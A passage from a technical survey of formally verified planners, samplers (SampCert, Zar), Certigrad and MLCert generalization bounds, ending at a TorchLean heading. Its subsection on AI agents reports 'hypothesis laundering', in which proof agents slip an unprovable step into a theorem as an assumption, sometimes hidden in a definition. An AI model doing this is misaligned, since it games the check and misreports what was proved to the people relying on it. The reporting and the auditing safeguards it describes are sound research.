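| Gauss–Seidel value iteration | 19 | 41 | 35 |
| Modified policy iteration | 27 | 42 | 35 |
| Policy iteration | 14 | 22 | 35 |

The verified data structures therefore reduce performance only slightly, and exact arithmetic causes most of the loss. Among the three iterative methods, Gauss–Seidel does worst with fractions because its numbers grow even within a single sweep. PRISM's policy iteration is not directly comparable because it evaluates policies only approximately.

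### Checking values from an unverified solver

The contraction argument works from any starting guess, so unverified code can supply the guess. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used a fast floating-point solver, written in Rust, for all but the last sweep. The verified program then did the last sweep in exact fractions and applied the stopping rule. This combination solved up to 40 of the 47 problems, almost as many as floating point alone, and its answers have the full guarantee.

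In the one-state world, suppose the Rust solver returns 9.99. An exact sweep gives 1 + 0.9 × 9.99 = 9.991, a change of 0.001, so the new estimate is within 0.009 of the true value. If a bug makes the solver return 7, the sweep gives 7.3, a change of 0.3, so the error could be as large as 2.7. The verified program then runs more sweeps, so a faulty solver can slow it down but cannot make it return a wrong answer.

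*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) applies the same idea to MDPs with too many states to list. Its example is a ring of computers, each of which works or fails depending on its own previous state and its neighbour's. With 19 computers there are 2^19 states, about half a million, but a small table for each computer is enough to describe all the transitions. The algorithm approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of simple functions, such as one that is 1 if computer 3 works and 0 otherwise.

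It finds the best weights by solving a linear program, which means optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unverified solver SoPlex does this, and a verified checker tests the answer. Suppose the task is to maximize x + y subject to x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 7. The solver returns x = 2 and y = 1, with a total of 3, together with the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5. The checker confirms that the point meets both constraints. It then multiplies the first constraint by 2/5 and the second by 1/5 and adds them to get x + y ≤ 3, which proves without a search that no allowed point has a larger total.

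For a ring of 19 computers, the linear program has 79,978 constraints, and the whole calculation took 92 seconds. For larger rings, SoPlex could not find an exact solution, so the planner gave no answer. The proof development has about 20,000 lines, two thirds of which concern code generation.

Once the weights stop changing, the theorem bounds the error in the value estimates by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change that one Bellman sweep would make. For γ = 0.9 the factor is 18, so a largest change of 0.1 allows an error of up to 1.8. The theorem does not guarantee a good approximation, since a weighted sum of simple functions may be a poor fit.

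### Sound bounds in floating point

In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) verified a planner that keeps its guarantee while using ordinary floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions. The planner solves a different problem, finding the highest or lowest probability of ever reaching a goal. This problem has no discounting, so a small change in the last sweep doesn't show that the error is small.

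Suppose that at each step an agent reaches the goal with probability 0.0001, fails permanently with probability 0.0001, and otherwise stays where it is. The true probability that it eventually reaches the goal is 0.5. Value iteration starting from 0 gives 0.0001 after one sweep, and a program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would return 0.0001.

Interval iteration runs a second calculation that starts from 1 and comes down. After one sweep the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.9999, which shows that they are still far from converging. The verified program rounds down in every operation for the lower bound and up in every operation for the upper bound, so rounding can widen the interval but can't push the true probability out of it.

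The proof goes down to LLVM, a low-level language that ordinary compiler tools turn into the binary. The specification holds after any number of sweeps, so the proof treats the decision to stop as a demonic choice, meaning the result must be correct whenever the program stops. A program that always returned 0 and 1 as its bounds would also satisfy the specification. Kohlen and colleagues prove that the interval becomes arbitrarily small in exact arithmetic, but they leave this out of the floating-point proof because rounding may prevent it. They report benchmark speeds competitive with those of unverified tools.

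### From a limit to a finite run

An earlier section left open how to prove that an agent's stored values are within 0.05 of the true ones. For an MDP with known probabilities, one exact sweep over the table is enough. If γ = 0.9 and the sweep changes no entry by more than 0.005, every entry is within 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05 of its true value. This holds whether the table came from a planner, Q-learning or a program with bugs. The convergence theorem gives a reason to expect the table to pass this check, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the theorem.

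An agent that has to learn usually lacks those probabilities, so a guarantee for its finite run needs a convergence rate. Zhang thinks rates would be straightforward to add to his framework. *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness* (2026) proves a version of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem that requires its condition to hold only over a finite number of steps. This version bounds how many times the tracked quantity can fluctuate, but not when the last fluctuation occurs.

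A rate for Q-learning would also depend on how often the agent visits the least-visited state-action pair and how quickly it moves around the whole state space. Both are facts about the unknown world, so someone would have to assume bounds on them. A rate also usually bounds only the average error over runs. If the expected squared error is 0.0001, a particular run can still have up to a 4% chance of being off by more than 0.05.

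The agent could instead estimate the probabilities from its experience and run the exact check on the estimated MDP, but the estimates would have to be very accurate. If they put 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, the values in the example could be off by as much as 0.9, 18 times the allowance.

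## SampCert: random sampling code proved to match its distribution

Many agents choose some of their actions at random. A Q-learning agent has to keep trying every action, and Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the agent's beliefs. Ordinary refinement cannot express these requirements, because a specification that allows two actions also allows code that always takes the first.

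Testing is also weak for randomized programs. McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by Construction for Probabilistic Programs*, point out that a test often cannot even show that a bug is present, since correct programs produce surprising runs too. Suppose an agent should take some action 90% of the time but does so only 89% of the time. After 3,600 runs, the shortfall is just two standard errors. If the probability were off by one in a million, equally strong evidence would require about 360 billion runs.

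### Refinement with probabilities

McIver and Morgan use the probabilistic guarded-command language, pGCL, which adds random choice to Dijkstra's small programming language. It replaces postconditions, which are true or false, with a reward function f that gives each outcome a nonnegative number. The expression wp(P, f) now stands for the expected value of f that program P guarantees. There are two rules for choices:

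```
A with probability p, otherwise B:   p · wp(A, f) + (1 − p) · wp(B, f)
A or B, left open (demonic choice):  the smaller of wp(A, f) and wp(B, f)
```

If f is 1 where some condition holds and 0 elsewhere, wp(P, f) is the guaranteed probability that the condition holds at the end. For a program without random choices this is always 1 or 0, which agrees with the ordinary weakest precondition. Refinement becomes an inequality:

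S ⊑ T if and only if wp(S, f) ≤ wp(T, f) for every f.

The order of random and demonic choices matters. Suppose a courier picks one of two roads with a fair coin, and a thief makes a demonic choice of which road to wait on. If the thief chooses first, the roads differ with probability 1/2. If the thief chooses after seeing the coin, the guaranteed probability that they differ is 0. McIver and Morgan do the same calculation for two coins, one random and one demonic.

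### An agent that explores one time in ten

Take an agent with two actions, one of which is best. The specification S requires it to take the best action with probability at least 0.9, and leaves the exact probability open. Write f(b) for the reward of the best action and f(o) for the reward of the other. The expected reward changes linearly with the probability, so its minimum lies at one end of the range from 0.9 to 1:

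wp(S, f) = min( 0.9 · f(b) + 0.1 · f(o), f(b) ).

The code T explores with probability 0.1 by choosing either action with equal chance, and otherwise takes the best one. It therefore takes the best action with probability 0.95:

wp(T, f) = 0.9 · f(b) + 0.1 · (½ · f(b) + ½ · f(o)) = 0.95 · f(b) + 0.05 · f(o).

This is the average of the two numbers inside the minimum. An average of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so the inequality holds for every f, and T refines S.

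| f(b) | f(o) | wp(S, f) | wp(T, f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |

An agent that explored 30% of the time would take the best action with probability 0.85 and would fail in the first row. The second row shows that S requires no exploration, so a program that always takes the best action also refines S. To rule that program out, the specification could also require the other action with probability at least 0.02. In pGCL, a single choice can have both minimum probabilities, and McIver and Morgan call this a "capricious coin".

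Hurd et al. (2005) illustrate what pGCL can express with a similar requirement that a program deliver the correct output with probability at least 0.95. If "correct" means the best action, T only just meets this requirement.

If a specification fixes every probability, a program that refines it must match each one exactly. For example, if S returns 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, a program that refines S must return 0 with probability at least 0.3 and 1 with probability at least 0.7. Since these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, neither can exceed its minimum. Proving that a sampler refines a given distribution therefore means proving that its output probabilities equal those of the distribution.

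### Other odds from a fair coin

Samplers usually start from random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and have to build every other probability from them. McIver and Morgan derive a program that returns 1 with any given probability p, and otherwise 0:

```
x := p
while 0 < x < 1:
    if x ≤ 1/2: q, r := 0, 2x
    else:       q, r := 2x − 1, 1
    x := q or r, each with probability 1/2
return x
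```

On each pass, the average of q and r equals the old x, so the expected final value is p. The final value is always 0 or 1, so it is 1 with probability p. For p = 0.9, the first flip gives 1 or 0.8, and from 0.8 the next flip gives 1 or 0.6. Each pass has an even chance of being the last, so the program needs two flips on average and runs forever with probability 0.

Each design step is proved separately, as in ordinary refinement. A more general version draws from any distribution over N values with at most 2N − 2 coin flips on average. For a fair die it averages 4 flips, and one more step turns it into Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao's optimal method, which averages 3⅔.

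### SampCert's Gaussian noise

Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics, so that the distribution of answers hardly depends on any one person's data. Suppose a count is 100 with Alice's record and 99 without it. With enough noise, an answer of 103 is almost equally likely in both cases.

The mathematics requires noise with exactly the right distribution, which floating point does not provide. Lean's developers cite an attack by Ilya Mironov that exploits this mismatch. Rounding leaves gaps between the answers a program can return, and the gaps for a count of 99 can differ from those for 100. An answer possible only for 100 reveals that Alice is in the database.

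*SampCert* (Tristan, 2024) describes a verified implementation of randomized algorithms for differential privacy, written in Lean with over 12,000 lines of proof. The implementation avoids rounding by using whole-number noise. Its best-known algorithm draws from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number z a probability proportional to exp(−z²/2σ²). For σ = 1, the noise is 0 about 40% of the time, 1 about 24% of the time, and −1 about 24% of the time.

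The sampler first draws a candidate y from a discrete Laplace distribution with scale t, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(−|y|/t). It keeps the candidate with a probability that depends on y, and otherwise starts again. If σ and t are both 1, that probability is exp(−(|y| − 1)²/2).

| Candidate y | Laplace weight | Chance of keeping it | Product | Product divided by the first row's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
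| 0 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.000 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.607 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.135 |

The last column equals exp(−y²/2), the weight that the Gaussian requires.

The program can keep a candidate with probability e^(−γ) without ever calculating an exponential. For γ between 0 and 1, it flips a coin that lands heads with probability γ, then one with probability γ/2, then γ/3, and so on until the first tails. The chance that the first n flips are all heads is γ^n/n!. The first tails therefore comes on an odd-numbered flip with probability

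1 − γ + γ²/2 − γ³/6 + ... = e^(−γ).

If γ is a fraction, each coin's probability is also a fraction. The program can simulate these coins from random bits using only whole-number arithmetic, so it never rounds.

In SampCert, the meaning of a program is a function that gives each possible result its probability. For a loop, this is the limit as the permitted number of passes grows. The theorem about the Gaussian sampler says that for every whole number z,

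probability of returning z = exp(−z²/2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−k²/2σ²),

where the sum runs over all whole numbers k. These probabilities add up to 1, so the theorem also shows that the sampler finishes with probability 1.

Another proof is needed to show that this noise protects privacy. It compares the distributions of the published answer for true counts of 99 and 100, using a measure of difference called the Rényi divergence. The comparison comes down to an inequality about the sum

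G(c) = Σ_z exp(−(z − c)²/2σ²),

namely that G(c) ≤ G(0) for every real number c. For σ = 0.5, for example, G(0) is about 1.27 and G(0.5) about 1.24. The Poisson summation formula from Fourier analysis, which Mathlib already contained, rewrites G(c) as a sum of cosine waves in c with positive coefficients. Every wave has a peak at c = 0, so no other value of c gives a larger sum.

### From Lean to Amazon's service

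Tristan reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses SampCert in its Clean Rooms Differential Privacy service. Clean Rooms lets companies analyse their combined data without showing each other the underlying records. AWS offers the privacy feature to customers with no experience of differential privacy, who would struggle to check the noise themselves.

SampCert generates its deployed code from the Lean definitions using its own extractor instead of Lean's compiler. According to Lean's developers, the trusted base therefore includes the extractor but not the compiler. This matters because ordinary compiled Lean programs rely on Lean's runtime, where tests of lean-zip found an overflow.

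But the extractor has no correctness proof. If it translated "less than" as "less than or equal to", the deployed sampler could have the wrong distribution while the theorem in Lean remained true. Whatever compiles and runs the extracted code must also be trusted. To avoid trusting the extractor, someone would have to check its output against the Lean definitions, much as the seL4 team checks GCC's output against the C code.

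Lean's developers report that SampCert draws discrete Gaussian noise more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, IBM's library for differential privacy. Exact arithmetic required much more computation in the verified MDP planners, where the fractions grew with every sweep. A sampler starts over for each draw, so its numbers stay small.

### Zar: one proof for many samplers

SampCert needs a separate proof for each new sampling algorithm, whereas Zar is a compiler, verified in Rocq, that turns any program in a small probabilistic language into a sampler (Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee, 2022, *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*). These programs can loop and can condition on an observation, which means discarding every run in which some condition fails.

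One of their examples flips a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails, counts the heads, and keeps the count only if it is prime. Zar compiles the biased coin into fair ones along these lines:

- If the first bit is 0, return heads.
- If the first two bits are 11, return tails.
- If they are 10, start again.

The sampler returns heads after the bit sequences 0, 100, 10100 and so on. These have probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 2/3. If the final count is not prime, the whole program starts again.

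Zar's main theorem guarantees that, as the number of samples grows, the proportion satisfying any given condition converges to that condition's probability in the source program. It does not bound how far the proportion in the first thousand samples can be from that probability. Zar also gives no bound on running time or on the number of random bits used. A program that conditions on a one-in-a-billion event would have to run about a billion times, on average, to produce one sample.

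The language handles only discrete outcomes, and every probability written in a program must be a fraction. Loops can still produce other probabilities, as in the method for e^(−γ) above. The trusted base includes Rocq's checker, the extraction to OCaml and a short driver program.

Bagnall and colleagues also provide a Python package for drawing whole numbers uniformly at random, a task that programmers often get wrong. For example, a programmer might simulate a die by taking a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and using the remainder after division by 6. Four of the six results then come from 43 byte values each, and the other two from 42 each.

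### Proofs that share the randomness

A coupling proof compares two randomized programs by imagining that they share their random draws. The person writing the proof can pair the draws in any way that preserves each program's correct distribution.

The exploring agent's code rolls a ten-sided die. On a 0, it flips a coin to choose between the two actions, and on any other roll it takes the best action. A reference program does the same, except that on a 0 it always takes the action that isn't best. If both use the same roll, the agent's code takes the best action whenever the reference program does. The reference program does this with probability 0.9, so the agent's code does it with probability at least 0.9. The proof doesn't require calculating the exact probability, 0.95.

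This resembles forward simulation, but it pairs random draws instead of matching steps. Simple couplings have a similar weakness, because they can only pair draws that the two programs make at the same point. They can't pair the draws if one program draws a number when it starts and the other draws it only when first needed. The earlier example had the same difference in timing, since the specification chose an action before the "ready" signal and its code chose afterwards.

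Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic*, developed Clutch, a logic for such cases that lets a proof pair random draws made at different times. They use it to prove that two programs are contextually equivalent, which means that replacing one with the other inside any larger program doesn't change the probabilities of that program's results. The programs can use functions that take other functions as arguments and memory that changes as the program runs. Gregersen and colleagues checked all their results in Rocq.

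If a simple sampler and a faster one are contextually equivalent, programmers can replace the first with the second inside a large agent without changing the distribution of the agent's behaviour.

### Where the random bits come from

SampCert and Zar both assume a source of independent, uniform random bits. Real systems usually get their bits from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. Bagnall and colleagues say that their extracted samplers are correct only if OCaml's generator meets their definition of uniformity.

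Strictly speaking, no such generator can meet it, because a generator with finitely many internal states can produce only finitely many different sequences. Someone could list the opening bits of every sequence, making each opening long enough that ideal bits would match one of them less than 1% of the time. The generator's output would always match one. Good generators make such patterns extremely hard to find, so in practice the theorem rests on a cryptographic assumption like those behind the Signal proof.

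The assumption fails completely if someone learns the seed. A thief who can predict the courier's coin does as well as one who has already seen it, so the courier's guaranteed chance of getting through falls from 1/2 to 0. Someone who can predict the noise in a published count can subtract it to recover the exact count. Predictable generators have caused serious failures, as in the Debian case.

The theorems also do not cover how long a draw takes. A sampler that loops may take longer to return some values than others, so an observer with a precise clock might learn something about the noise.

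### What exact sampling means for an agent

Many agents choose actions with the softmax rule, which gives action i a probability proportional to exp(v[i]/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much the agent explores. With τ = 0.1, actions with the values 0.93, 1.00 and 0.70 from the first example get probabilities of about 0.32, 0.65 and 0.03.

SampCert's methods would make an exact softmax sampler possible. The program could pick one of the three actions uniformly, keep it with probability exp(−(1.00 − v[i])/0.1), and otherwise start again. A proof could then show that the program returns each action with exactly its softmax probability, given the stored values and a source of random bits.

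This sampler does not refine the first example's specification, which allows only actions within 0.1 of the best, because it takes action 2, which is 0.30 below the best, about 3% of the time. Over 100 decisions, it has a 96% chance of taking action 2 at least once. A sampler that matches its distribution exactly would take action 2 at this rate even if the action were dangerous.

Probabilistic refinement can also express a rule that must hold on every run. Let f be 1 for allowed actions and 0 for forbidden ones. The specification requires wp(T, f) = 1, but softmax over all three actions gives 0.97. If the agent removes the forbidden action, action 2, before sampling, wp(T, f) becomes 1, and the other two actions have probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.67.

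For a sampler that reads random bits, this guarantee does not depend on the quality of the generator. If some sequence of n bits could make the sampler return action 2, that action would have a probability of at least 2^(−n). Its probability is 0, so no sequence of bits can produce it, even if an attacker chooses every bit. The attacker could still decide which of the other two actions the agent takes.

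## Certigrad and MLCert: proofs about a training program and about a trained classifier

A planner can check its table of values if it knows the MDP's probabilities, but most trained networks have no such precise model of their task. Certigrad (2017) instead proves that the training program computes what its designers intended. MLCert (2019) bounds how often a trained network will be wrong on new examples, wherever its weights came from. Both were prototypes, and later libraries contain much more of the mathematics.

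### Certigrad's theorem

A training program adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. To do this, it computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Mistakes in gradient code are hard to notice because noisy data or a poor choice of model can also make training stall. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, a system written in Lean so that such a mistake would make a proof fail.

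Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs. Each node in such a graph is either an ordinary operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or a random draw whose distribution may depend on earlier nodes. The last nodes hold costs, and the loss is the expected total cost over all the random draws. A program can rarely calculate that expectation exactly, so it draws samples and estimates the gradient from them. Certigrad's main theorem states that

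average of the program's estimates over all random draws = gradient of the expected cost.

An estimate with this property is unbiased. Suppose the graph draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient with respect to θ is 2θ. A program can write z as θ + e, where e is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and return the derivative 2(θ + e). For θ = 1, one estimate might be 3.4 and the next −0.6, but the average over many draws approaches 2.

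The expression z²(z − θ) also averages 2θ, but for θ = 1 its variance is 30 instead of 4. Both expressions satisfy the theorem, although training with the second would be much noisier. Certigrad can rewrite a graph so that its random draws no longer depend on the weights, as in the first method. A separate theorem shows that this rewriting is sound.

### The bugs that the proof exposed

Selsam and colleagues show how a failed proof locates a bug with the function log(1 + e^x). Suppose a programmer thinks its derivative is 1/(1 + e^x). Lean simplifies the correctness claim to

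1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x),

which is false for every x except 0. The right-hand side is what the program should have returned.

Certigrad's developers first proved a simple, slow version correct. They then wrote a faster one that stores and reuses intermediate results, and set out to prove that it computes the same thing. The faster code was short but contained two mistakes, one conceptual and one syntactic, and the proof exposed both.

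The specification had gaps too. The first version did not require every node to have a unique name, or certain nodes to be differentiable for all values of the random draws. Selsam and colleagues later had to add another condition, that the integrals in the theorem exist. Anyone who uses Certigrad for a new model must prove that the model meets these conditions. An automatic procedure proved this for the model that Selsam and colleagues tested.

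Certigrad assumes its calculus as axioms. A small omission in an axiom can make every theorem worthless. For example, the axiom "x/x = 1 for every x" forgets to exclude 0, and it gives

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

Selsam and colleagues deliberately left some conditions of this kind out of the first draft of Certigrad to save work. They restored the conditions later without having to change the code. The axioms are still part of the trusted base, as is the sampler for the normal distribution.

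### Real numbers in the proof, floating point in the run

Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The network encodes each image as a few random numbers and reconstructs the image from them. On two processor cores, the loss fell at the same rate as with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Much of this speed comes from Eigen, an unverified library that does the matrix arithmetic.

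The theorem is about real numbers, but the program that trained the autoencoder used floating point. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that this technically invalidates the specification. For example, the corrected derivative above, e^x/(1 + e^x), is almost exactly 1 at x = 100. But in 32-bit floating point, e^100 is too large to represent, so the computer stores infinity, divides infinity by infinity and gets "not a number". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) correctly gives 1. Because the two formulas are equal over the real numbers, a programmer can't use Certigrad's theorem to choose between them. TorchLean, covered in the next section, has a newer proof about automatic differentiation.

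Even in exact arithmetic, correct gradients do not guarantee a good network. Suppose the loss is w², the weight starts at 1, and each update subtracts 1.5 times the gradient 2w. The weight becomes −2, then 4, then −8, moving further from the minimum at 0 even though every gradient is correct. Certigrad's theorem does not cover the rule that turns gradients into updates. The theorem still holds if half the training labels are wrong, because the program then computes correct gradients of a misleading loss.

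### The bound for a trained classifier

Bagnall and Stewart's *Certifying the True Error* describes MLCert, whose proofs are in Rocq. Its theorems bound the difference between a classifier's measured accuracy and its true accuracy, which is the probability that it labels a new example correctly.

Accuracy on the training examples can be misleading because the training program chose the weights to fit those examples. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. That person still has only an even chance of guessing the next flip.

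For a classifier that someone fixes before drawing m independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²m).

A trained classifier depends on the examples, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. But we can apply it to every classifier that training could have produced and add up the probabilities. A network with N weights of b bits each has 2^(bN) possible settings, so the chance that any of them looks too good by more than ε is at most

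2^(bN) · e^(−2ε²m).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = sqrt( (bN ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy is at most ε below the training accuracy. The last row of the table uses the simpler inequality for a fixed classifier, which has no bN ln 2 term.

| Classifier | Examples | Largest gap for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weights of 16 bits, measured on its training data | 60,000 | 0.30 |
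| 1 billion weights of 16 bits, measured on its training data | 1 million | 74 |
| Any fixed model, measured on fresh data | 10,000 | 0.015 |

A gap of 74 is useless because accuracy cannot exceed 1. The number of weights dominates the formula, so the gap depends mainly on the number of examples per weight. With 16-bit weights, 60 examples per weight give a gap of 0.30, and a gap of 0.05 requires about 2,200 examples per weight.

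The gap of 0.015 applies only if the test examples were not used to train or choose the model. If a team fixes 1,000 models in advance, tests them all on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, the gap rises to 0.024. If the team designs each new model after seeing the last one's score, even 0.024 may be too small.

### MLCert's two networks

Because the sum covers every possible setting of the weights, the theorem holds for any training method. MLCert can therefore use a network trained in TensorFlow without assuming that TensorFlow is correct. A script turns the trained weights into Rocq definitions, and Rocq's extraction turns those definitions into an OCaml or Haskell program.

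MLCert's developers trained two small networks on 240,000 handwritten digits and tested them on another 40,000. One network used 2 bits per weight, with a few shared numbers to scale the weights, and the other used 16 bits per weight. The chance that any one of the guarantees in the table fails is at most one in a billion.

| Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from test data |
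|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but its guarantee from the training data is much worse because it has many more possible settings. The separate test set gives better guarantees for both networks.

Rounding does not weaken these guarantees as it does Certigrad's. The inequality holds for whatever function the program computes, including its rounding errors, as long as the deployed program gives the same answers as the one the developers measured. However, unverified code fed the images to the program and counted the correct answers, and the guarantee depends on that count being right. The trusted base also includes extraction and some axioms about vectors, floating point and probability.

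A network can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. One that labels every image 7 is right about a tenth of the time on both training digits and new ones, so its gap is almost zero and it satisfies the bound. MLCert's theorem would cover this network even if a bug in the gradient code had produced it.

### Larger classes of functions

MLCert's bound counts two networks separately even if they differ only in the last bit of one weight and give the same answer for every image. The bound also fails for classifiers with real-valued parameters, because there are infinitely many such classifiers.

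*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) deals with a simple infinite class. A decision stump answers "yes" for numbers up to some threshold and "no" above it. A learner can use the largest "yes" example as its threshold, so it errs only on numbers between that example and the true threshold. If this stretch contains more than 1% of the probability, each example had at least a 1% chance of landing in it, but all of them missed. The chance that 459 examples all miss is below 0.99^459, or about 1%.

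The pen-and-paper proof usually chooses an interval below the true threshold that has exactly 1% of the probability. Such an interval may not exist if a single number there has 5% of the probability, and a formal proof has to handle that case.

Rademacher complexity measures larger classes by how well they can fit random labels. A fair coin flip labels each of m examples +1 or −1, and the classifier in the class that agrees with the most labels is chosen. The complexity is that classifier's share of agreements minus its share of disagreements, averaged over all possible coin flips. It is 0 for a class with a single classifier. For a class with just "always +1" and "always −1", it is about 0.08 with 100 examples. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1.

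For classifiers with two possible answers, a standard bound on the gap is

complexity + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind in Lean. The bound can be much tighter than one based on counting weights, but if a network is large enough to memorise random labels, the first term is already 1, so the bound is useless.

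AI4SLT includes a Lean proof of Dudley's integral bound, which measures the size of a class of functions by how many balls it takes to cover the class. If N(r) is the number of balls of radius r needed, the integral adds up the square root of ln N(r) over all radii. A class therefore counts as small if most of its functions are near-copies of a few others. The library also has theorems that measure only the functions near the best one, which gives tighter bounds than measuring the whole class.

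For a large network, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) avoids measuring the network's own class. It trains a second, surrogate model for which a good bound is available and compares the two models' answers on unlabelled data. If the large network is wrong on an example and the surrogate is right, they must disagree, so

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Suppose the surrogate's error is at most 5% with probability 99%, and the surrogate and the large network disagree on 3% of 10,000 fresh examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, their true rate of disagreement is at most 4.5%, again with probability 99%. The large network's error is therefore at most 9.5% with probability at least 98%, however large the network is. This method needs a surrogate that is simple enough to have a good bound but still agrees with the network most of the time.

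### Gaps in the textbooks

Formal proofs of these theorems need conditions that textbooks often omit. The Rademacher argument concerns the largest gap over all classifiers in a class. If the class is uncountable, that gap may not be measurable, in which case the event that it exceeds ε has no defined probability. Sonoda and colleagues worked out sufficient conditions themselves because they could not find them in the standard texts.

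Zhang and colleagues had to add several assumptions to AI4SLT that certain averages exist, because Lean defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. Without these assumptions, a theorem might bound a quantity that is 0 in Lean but infinite in ordinary mathematics.

Some textbook theorems are stated more generally than they are proved. A. W. van der Vaart's *Asymptotic Statistics* states a lower bound on the error of any estimator for a broad class of loss functions, but the proof begins by restricting both the loss functions and the estimators. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes both restrictions in its Lean theorem, so the theorem covers only the cases that the published proof covers.

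### How agents helped, and how they went wrong

The AI4SLT library is about 30,000 lines long and took about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a 2025 model. The agent proved about 15% of the library alone, and for another 40% people first wrote out a full proof in ordinary language. When people did not point the agent to existing lemmas, about 70% of its first attempts failed. A structured task file with the exact statement, the useful lemmas and a detailed plan cut that failure rate to about 15%.

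The agent was worse at noticing false statements. Three passed several rounds of its own checks. In each case, it kept failing to finish the proof and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found a counterexample.

Wei and colleagues describe a more deceptive failure they call hypothesis laundering, in which an agent that cannot prove a step adds it to the theorem as an assumption. The Signal team guarded against this by accepting only proofs of approved specifications. In a proof about classifiers, an agent could assume that training accuracy is within 0.01 of true accuracy, and the generalization bound would follow immediately. An agent can also hide the assumption inside a definition, where readers are less likely to see it.

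To prevent this, Wei and colleagues had one agent trace every assumption to a passage in the textbook or to a technical requirement of Lean. It caught several unjustified assumptions, including an extra condition on the loss function in van der Vaart's theorem, and the other agents had to work without them. People also audited the final theorems.

Putting the parts of a formal statement in the wrong order can be as damaging as adding an assumption. AI4SLT has a theorem about fitting a linear model to n examples with noise of variance σ². In the textbook result, the error is at most C · σ² · r/n with high probability, where r is the number of independent features and C is the same constant for every problem. The Lean statement that Zhang and colleagues print introduces n, the model and the estimator before stating that suitable constants exist, so C may depend on all three.

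That version is almost trivial. For any one problem, we can choose C so large that even a terrible estimator meets the bound 90% of the time. The required probability contains a second constant, which we can choose so that 90% is enough. The proof may well provide constants that work for every problem, but the statement does not require them.

### Why no proof covers the deployment data

Every bound in this section assumes that the examples come independently from some distribution D and that new inputs will come from D too. The theorems hold for every D, so nobody has to know what D is. But whether next month's inputs will come from the same distribution as last year's examples is an empirical question.

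No theorem that assumes only facts about past data can guarantee that a trained classifier will be highly accurate on future data. Two worlds could be identical until Monday, when people in one of them start writing the digit 1 the way they used to write 7. Data from before Monday have the same distribution in both worlds, so a training program run on them returns any given classifier with the same probability in both. But a classifier that reads the new 1s correctly in one world misreads the old 7s in the other.

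Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of daytime pictures and 50% of night pictures. If 2% of the test pictures were taken at night, its accuracy is 98%, and 10,000 fresh examples would probably support a guarantee of about 96.5%. If half the pictures in deployment are taken at night, its accuracy falls to 74.5%.

A theorem can allow for some change between testing and deployment. If no event's probability changes by more than d, accuracy falls by at most d. In the example, d is 0.48 and accuracy actually falls by 0.235, which is within the bound. But somebody still has to assume a value for d. Engineers can detect a change that has already happened by comparing recent inputs with the training data, but they can't rule out a later one this way.

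The independence assumption can also fail. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one car journey contain far less information than 10,000 separate pictures, but the formula for the gap uses the same sample size for both.

An agent can also change the distribution by how it chooses actions. Suppose a network rates 1% of actions far too high and the rest correctly. An agent that picks an action at random will pick an overrated one 1% of the time. If it instead rates 100 independently drawn actions and picks the highest-rated one, it will pick an overrated action about 63% of the time.

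## TorchLean and networks verified over the reals but run in floating point

MLCert bounds a classifier's average error, but an agent that picks the highest-rated of many actions tends to pick the ones its network gets wrong. A guarantee about every input would prevent this. Neural-network verification proves that the output has a stated property for every input in a limited region. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds nearly every result.

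### What a verifier proves

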